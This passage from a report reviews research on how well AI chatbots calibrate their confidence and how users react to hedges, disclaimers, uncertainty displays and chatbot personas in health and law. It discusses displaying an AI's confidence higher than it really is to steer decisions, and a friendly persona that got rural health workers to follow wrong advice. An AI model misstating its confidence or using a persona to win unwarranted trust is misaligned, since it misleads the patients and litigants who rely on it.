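The trained versions had almost no calibration error, but they chose a wrong statement more often than the untrained model when none was correct. The untrained model had avoided such errors mainly by abstaining on most items. A law firm can compare a calibrated model's probability with its own threshold, but good calibration alone does not make the model cautious. A firm that worries about false citations would have to set a stricter threshold than the model's default.

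A simpler safeguard is to ask two models and accept an answer only if they agree. Demir paired Gemini 3.8 Flash with a cheap decision model of Jev's type. Wrong citations fell from 18.4% of items to 9.4%, while needless referrals to a person rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. The pair is better if a wrong citation does more than about 1.1 times as much harm as a needless referral, which is surely true in court. The second model added about 1% to the cost. This is good evidence for a cross-check on the task Demir tested, where the cited case exists and the options are listed. A chatbot that drafts a whole brief would first need some way to pick out each claim to check.

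### How well current models do

Some of the best commercial models are now fairly well calibrated on certain tasks. In the test by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both had a Brier score of 0.103. A human volunteer who answered the same questions with internet access, at a minute each, scored 0.105. But Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model from the same generation, scored 0.367, worse than older Google models. Users who switch to a cheaper or newer model can't assume its confidence is equally well calibrated.

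OpenAI's models look more overconfident than Anthropic's. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time, a gap close to GPT-6 Sol's on medical examination questions. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find and mildly overconfident when it was buried in other material.

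Stating confidence accurately is harder for forecasts. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested models on 300 questions from a prediction market, and their expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.120 to 0.395. Only Claude Opus 4.5 did better than a forecaster who always stated 40%, the share of questions that resolved as yes. A litigant who asks about the chance of winning is asking for a forecast, so this result may be more relevant to law than an examination score.

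Longer reasoning has had inconsistent effects. For the five reasoning models that Michael and colleagues tested, the correlation between stated confidence and the true chance of being right averaged 0.94, compared with 0.48 for the other models. Yet GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning had the worst calibration on the prediction-market questions. Demir also cites research across twenty datasets, which found that training a model to reason could make it worse at abstaining.

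The evidence on ordinary legal questions is thinner. On questions about Indian law, *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* reported confident error rates of 31.7% for Meta AI, 15.0% for Perplexity and 6.7% for ChatGPT. The researchers rightly do not treat these rates as a measure of calibration, because even a perfectly calibrated model makes some confident errors. The rates do show that the choice of chatbot matters a great deal.

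### What developers publish

Buyers and users can't easily make that choice, because developers rarely publish calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked at the public reports for nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 3. Each report included results from dozens of ability and safety tests, but none included a calibration figure. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 had included one, but later reports did not.

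The review was illustrative rather than complete, and it predates the newest models. Developers may also measure calibration without publishing it. Still, reporting it would take little extra work, since most of their tests already check whether each answer is right and would only need to record a confidence value with it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense want every benchmark and leaderboard to show a calibration score next to accuracy. The penalty for wrong answers that Kalai and colleagues propose would complement this, because developers can ignore a separate calibration score more easily than a lower main score.

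Medicine and law would need more than an average measure of how accurately a model states its confidence. A hospital would want separate figures for emergencies and different groups of patients, and a court would want them for different kinds of legal question.

### From many answers to one person

Patients can't tell from a 90% confidence score whether the answer they received is right, even if the score is perfectly calibrated, but it can help them decide whether a second opinion is worth the cost.

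A model's stated confidence may also be wrong for an unusual question, since errors were higher on new kinds of question in Damani and colleagues' experiments. In an extreme case, the model in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* greatly overestimated its chances on open conjectures. The model chose the conjectures itself, taking only those it gave at least a 50% chance. Selecting the highest estimates tends to select ones that are too high, so this result probably exaggerates the model's usual overconfidence. But litigants make a similar selection when they ask a chatbot for their strongest argument. The chatbot is most likely to have overestimated the chance of success for the argument it rates highest.

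Training for calibration requires questions with known answers, and many real problems have none. Doctors disagreed about whether one of the asthma patients in the triage tests needed to go to an emergency department, and nobody can look up whether a legal settlement was a good one. Developers can train on exam questions and decided cases, but they have to assume that the calibration carries over to less clear-cut questions.

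Long answers are also difficult because they can easily contain an error even if each claim is probably right, as can a brief with several citations. A single confidence figure for the whole reply doesn't tell the user which claim to check. If the model states a high figure for each claim, the user may not notice how likely it is that at least one is wrong. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense regard confidence in open-ended answers as an unsolved research problem and grouping answers by meaning as a starting point.

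A model also can't take account of facts that the user leaves out. Suppose 1,000 people describe the same symptom in the same words, and 40 of them have an emergency. A model that puts the danger at 4% is perfectly calibrated for that message. With the 5% threshold from the earlier example, all 1,000 should stay at home. But suppose 100 of these people have spent weeks in bed and didn't mention it, and 25 of those 100 have an emergency. Their risk is 25%, and the risk for everyone else is 1.7%. Asking one question about recent activity would identify the 100 people who should go to hospital.

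No adjustment to the stated 4% could do that. The man who replaced salt with bromide also needed to be asked what he wanted the substitute for. Kalai and colleagues point out that tests that score answers only as right or wrong give a model no credit for asking a question. Such tests therefore discourage clarifying questions in the same way as they discourage "I don't know".

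## How users respond when a system shows its uncertainty

Training can make a model's stated confidence more accurate, but a patient or litigant still has to act on it. Most experiments on this changed what people saw on the screen, such as a probability, a hedge or a warning, and then measured their decisions. Showing uncertainty sometimes reduced overreliance but never eliminated it.

### Calibrated forecasts of rain and loan repayment

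Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, tested whether people act differently when a system's probabilities become accurate. In the first experiment, 150 people imagined planning an outdoor activity on 20 days. For each day, they saw the forecast chance of rain and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to cancel. They then found out whether it had rained and rated their trust in the system. In the second experiment, 175 people played loan officers, who could revise their decision on each loan after seeing the predicted chance of repayment. They gained or lost up to 10 cents per loan.

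The forecasts came from a small neural network, not a chatbot. Isotonic regression cut its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans, while accuracy stayed at about 80%. Each person saw one of five versions of the system, with 30 people per version for rain and 35 for loans. One version showed the original probabilities and another showed the calibrated ones. Two more showed the same two sets adjusted for how people perceive probability. The fifth showed adjusted numbers with random outcomes, so its forecasts had no predictive value.

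Calibration alone barely changed how closely people's decisions correlated with the forecasts. The version with both calibration and the adjustment had a significantly higher correlation than every other version, except that for loans its lead over the adjusted but uncalibrated forecasts could be due to chance. Stated trust was about the same for all versions except the worthless one, which scored lower.

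Correlation is a poor way to detect the benefit of calibration, however. Suppose a system forecasts 50%, 70% and 90% for three days when the true chances of rain are 30%, 50% and 70%. Someone whose ratings rise steadily with the forecast will have a perfect correlation whether they see the forecasts or the true chances. But if they cancel their plans whenever the chance is above 60%, they will cancel twice if they see the forecasts and once if they see the true chances. The experiments therefore show only that calibration didn't make people follow the forecasts more closely, and it may still have changed their decisions.

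### Correcting for how people perceive probability

The adjustment comes from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people make risky choices. People tend to give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. If a system reports a probability p, the theory gives its weight in a person's decision as

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

The number γ sets the strength of the distortion, and at γ = 1 there is none. Nizri and colleagues used 0.71, an estimate for Americans from an international survey. For a reported 90%, the formula gives 0.928 / 1.177, so people treat it as about 79%. To make them act on a true 79%, the system should therefore report 90%. The formula has no simple inverse, and the researchers' approximation would display about 93.5% instead.

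The adjusted number is no longer the true probability. This matters most for small risks, which are common in health. With the same γ, the system would display a true 10% danger as about 4.5%. In the earlier emergency example, a person should go to hospital if the danger is above 5%. Someone who perceives 4.5% as 10% will go, but someone who takes the number literally will stay at home. A doctor who sees the figure would also underestimate the risk, and an auditor would find the system badly calibrated.

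The argument for overstating an AI's confidence is that the displayed number is there to help people decide. Nizri and colleagues cite experiments by Vodrahalli and colleagues in which people made more accurate final decisions when an AI appeared more confident than it was. Overstated confidence can help people who would otherwise ignore good advice, but it would be risky for a chatbot whose users already accept many of its wrong answers.

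The adjustment also may not have worked by correcting people's perception. It pushes numbers towards 0% and 100%, and people may find extreme numbers easier to act on. A less deceptive option, which the experiments did not test, would be to show the true 10% and explain that this risk is high enough to justify a hospital visit.

### What readers infer from an explanation

Chatbots usually answer in prose without stating the probability that they are right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much of a model's confidence readers pick up from its answers. Each of 301 participants in the United States read a model's answers to 40 questions and estimated the chance that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions.

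The models' token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored 0.59 to 0.60, not far above chance. On the multiple-choice questions, they also thought the models were more accurate than they were. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the gap may be smaller in everyday use.

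In a second experiment, the models opened their explanations with phrases such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Readers' confidence appropriately followed this wording, but it also rose with the length of the explanation. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while the briefest answers consisted only of a statement of confidence. Readers were most confident in the long explanations but no better at telling which answers were right (an AUROC of 0.54, against 0.57 for the briefest answers). A patient who asks a chatbot for more detail may therefore become more confident in an answer that is no more likely to be correct.

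Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence, by keeping only the ratings where the two matched. In those ratings, readers were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This was a reanalysis of existing ratings, so nobody in the study used a chatbot that hedged accurately.

Readers' answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate, though. Across the multiple-choice experiments, people chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't help much if the reader has no better answer, so the same warning is more useful to a patient who can call a doctor.

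### Hedges in medical answers

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 404 Americans answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions in September 2023. They were allowed to look things up. Most saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which the researchers had adapted from real answers by Microsoft's Copilot. Half of the AI's answers were wrong. For two groups, half of the answers opened with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or impersonally ("It's not clear, but it seems..."). The rest of each answer stayed the same.

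| | AI, no hedges | AI, first-person hedges | AI, impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Answered correctly | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Willingness to use the AI (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

First-person hedges significantly reduced users' agreement with the AI and raised their accuracy. They also made people less willing to use the system, which gives a company a commercial reason to avoid them. Impersonal hedges had no significant effect on any of the three measures. But the two kinds of hedge did not differ significantly on agreement or accuracy, so the evidence that first-person hedges work better is weak.

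An exploratory analysis shows how often people were right on each kind of answer.

| What people saw | Correct when the AI was wrong | Correct when the AI was right |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 64.7% | 77.9% |
| AI that never hedged | 33.0% | 88.5% |
| First-person group, answer without a hedge | 43.6% | 92.2% |
| First-person group, answer with a hedge | 52.0% | 89.2% |
| Impersonal group, answer without a hedge | 32.8% | 94.8% |
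| Impersonal group, answer with a hedge | 48.0% | 83.1% |

About half of people still gave the wrong answer when the AI was wrong but expressed uncertainty. First-person hedges may have made people more careful in general, since people who saw them also did better when the AI gave a wrong answer without a hedge. Impersonal hedges seem to have affected only how people responded to the answers that contained them.

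Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so people could not use a hedge to judge whether an answer was right. Their figures can be used to make a rough estimate of what accurate hedging would add. If first-person hedges appeared on all the wrong answers and none of the right ones, average accuracy would be (52.0 + 92.2)/2, or about 72%. If they appeared only on the right answers, it would be about 66%. For impersonal hedges, the two figures are about 71% and 58%. These estimates assume that people would react to reliable hedges as they did to random ones, but people who learned from experience that the hedges were reliable might take them more seriously.

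People who had the AI scored low partly because it was designed to be wrong half the time. The figures in the first two rows suggest that access to an AI that never hedged would help people on such questions if it was right more than about 75% of the time. Many current models probably exceed that on common medical questions, but average accuracy is a poor guide for a patient with an unusual illness.

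People with the AI also checked much less. In the AI group without hedges, only 19% of answers drew on the person's own internet search, compared with 93% in the group without AI. In the first-person group, a hedge raised the figure from 23% to 34%, still far below the level without AI.

### Scores, diagrams and highlighted words

A newer experiment used similar questions and measures but displayed uncertainty graphically. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information, and another saw a single score for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer, with a score for each argument. The fourth saw uncertain words highlighted in red.

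None of the displays made people significantly more accurate. The group without a display got 65.7% of questions right, and the other groups got between 61.7% and 64.8%. The highlighted words increased agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%. With the diagram, people checked less often. They clicked on a source for 32% of questions, compared with 56% without any display, and searched the web for 25%, compared with 34%.

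Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram may have let people judge reliability without looking elsewhere. But people's accuracy did not rise, so the diagram may equally have made the answer look as if someone had already checked it. The word highlighting relied on token probabilities, which can be low even when the claim is certain, because a word has good synonyms.

The result is compatible with the earlier one on hedges, because a hedge always expresses doubt, whereas these displays could also show high confidence in a wrong answer. The researchers deliberately chose answers without regard to the quality of their uncertainty estimates, because current methods are often overconfident even about wrong answers. Better calibration might have made the displays more useful. But the diagram's effect on checking is a reason to test a display with users before adding it to a medical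 chatbot.

### A friendly voice and an official one

The identity a system adopts can also encourage users to trust it. In *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2026) showed mock chatbot conversations to 61 community health workers in rural Rajasthan, India. The conversations gave advice, about half of it wrong, on matters such as vaccination and family resistance to hospital births, and the workers said whether they would follow it.

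The advice came in four versions: a neutral one, one citing what most health workers in the area did, one with a story about a fellow worker, and one citing Health Department guidelines. The table combines routine and harder questions, using counts calculated from the published percentages.

| Chatbot's voice | Followed correct advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 21 of 25 | 18 of 33 |
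| What most local workers do | 23 of 29 | 20 of 29 |
| Friendly fellow worker | 24 of 28 | 34 of 36 |
| Health Department | 35 of 39 | 2 of 25 |

The workers liked the friendly chatbot best, choosing it in 53 of 61 comparisons, and followed nearly all of its wrong advice. They chose the Health Department version in only 11 of 61, but almost always rejected its wrong advice. A developer who selected a chatbot's personality based on user preference would have selected the most dangerous of the four.

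Friendliness may be only part of the explanation. The story also gave workers a reason to believe the advice, because in it a colleague had done the same thing. They could not know that this was false. Wadhwa and colleagues accept that trusting a peer in this way can be reasonable.

The official voice may have worked because these workers had training in the real guidelines. One said the formal style made her slow down and compare the advice with what she knew. Patients lack this training, so a chatbot that cites a health department could make wrong advice more convincing to them. The study supports caution about warm, personal voices, but it is weak evidence that an official tone would protect patients.

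### Telling users about a model's limits

Another approach is to explain a system's weaknesses before people use it. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, gave 418 people in the UK an introduction to an AI that assesses skin lesions for melanoma. One group saw no example predictions, and three others saw confident ones, unconfident ones or both. A fifth group saw both kinds and also learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the AI's prediction. Everyone then rated 15 predictions for trust and likely accuracy.

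The examples alone made little difference. Compared with showing no examples, explaining the weakness affected how closely people's ratings matched the AI's real performance, but not consistently. The difference was significant for three of six performance benchmarks when people rated trust and four of six when they estimated accuracy. It did not appear in a general questionnaire about trust in the system.

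The set of 15 cases people saw explained about 31% of the variation in how well their trust matched the AI's performance, while the introduction added about 3%. Ventura and colleagues conclude that experience matters more than information given in advance. But part of the 31% results from how the match is calculated. If everyone states 70% trust, people who see an AI that is right 70% of the time will look better calibrated than those who see one that is right 50% of the time. The cases explained only about 6% of the variation in the raw trust ratings.

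Ratings did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases, which is unsurprising because people did not learn which predictions were right. They also made no decisions about their own skin, so we can't tell whether someone who knew a blurred photo could mislead the AI would take a better one or see a doctor.

### General warnings and specific doubts

The oldest safeguard, a sentence saying that the chatbot is not a doctor, has become less common. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) reports that disclaimers appeared in 26.3% of answers to medical questions in 2022 and 0.97% in 2025. The 2022 figure comes from one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the size of the fall is uncertain. Disclaimers were especially rare in answers about medication safety and drug interactions (2.5%) and about emergencies (4.8%), where a mistake can do the most harm.

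Chatbots still often tell people to see a professional. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) analysed 35,055 answers about mental health. The model recommended consulting a professional in 85% of them, but only 11% included a statement that it was not qualified to give medical advice. When the question came from a patient or caregiver, 95% of answers recommended a professional. The two studies covered different questions and models, so the 11% does not show that disclaimers have become more common again.

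People learn very little about their own case from advice that appears in 95% of answers, just as with the blanket warnings discussed earlier. The advice may still be sensible in mental health, where many people who ask could benefit from professional help.

None of these experiments directly compared a general warning with a specific statement of doubt. General warnings may help, since Villavicencio and colleagues cite work by Metzger and colleagues in which disclaimers about a model's limits reduced excessive trust. But in the Sichuan hospital trial, patients' treatment changed even though the chatbot's screens carried a standing reminder to follow the doctor's recommendations.

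Readers' explanations of the hedges suggest why a specific doubt might work better. Of the 186 people who saw hedges in Kim and colleagues' experiment, 102 thought the AI had trouble answering that particular question. A few thought it was avoiding liability or following a rule against giving medical advice, which would give them no reason to doubt the answer. A warning under every answer is likely to encourage these last explanations. Such a warning may protect the company in court, as OpenAI hopes its terms of use will, without making users more careful.

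### Naming the fact to check

A statement of doubt is more useful if it tells the user what to do next, but detail helps only if the user can check it and does so. In the quiz tournament described earlier, Gor and colleagues found that players abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when the AI's explanation cited specific clues from the question. The players could compare the explanation with the clue straight away. But they also tended to trust explanations that included quotations or resembled the question, even though these were not the features that predicted whether the AI was right.

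In law, a chatbot could tell users which facts to check. It could have told Graciela Dela Torre that her chances depended on whether she had signed a release and whether the court had dismissed the case with prejudice, both of which she could look up. When it cites a decision, it could tell the user to search for the decision in a court database before filing and to leave out the citation if the decision isn't there. The warning "AI can make mistakes" applies equally to every sentence in a brief, so it doesn't help a litigant decide what to check first.

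The advice should also name a reliable place to check, because a second chatbot may reinforce the mistake. In a study of quiz teams with two AI teammates each, teams failed to adopt a correct suggestion 64.5% of the time when one of the AI teammates agreed with the team's own wrong answer.

In health, the equivalent is a sign that should send the user to a doctor. In the earlier example, 40 of 1,000 people with the same symptom have an emergency, including 25 of the 100 who have spent weeks in bed. A visit counts as a loss of 5 units and an untreated emergency as a loss of 100. If the chatbot accurately says the danger is 4%, everyone stays at home and the total loss is 4,000 units. If it tells everyone to go, the loss is 5,000. If it says that the symptom is probably harmless but that anyone who has spent weeks in bed should go to hospital now, and everyone follows this advice, the loss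 is 2,000.

If only half of the 100 go, the cost is 3,000, which is still lower than with either of the simpler messages. The calculation assumes the chatbot names the right sign and users can recognise it. Some of the chatbots' triage advice described earlier depended on a ketone reading, and for most people getting one is harder than knowing how long they have been in bed.
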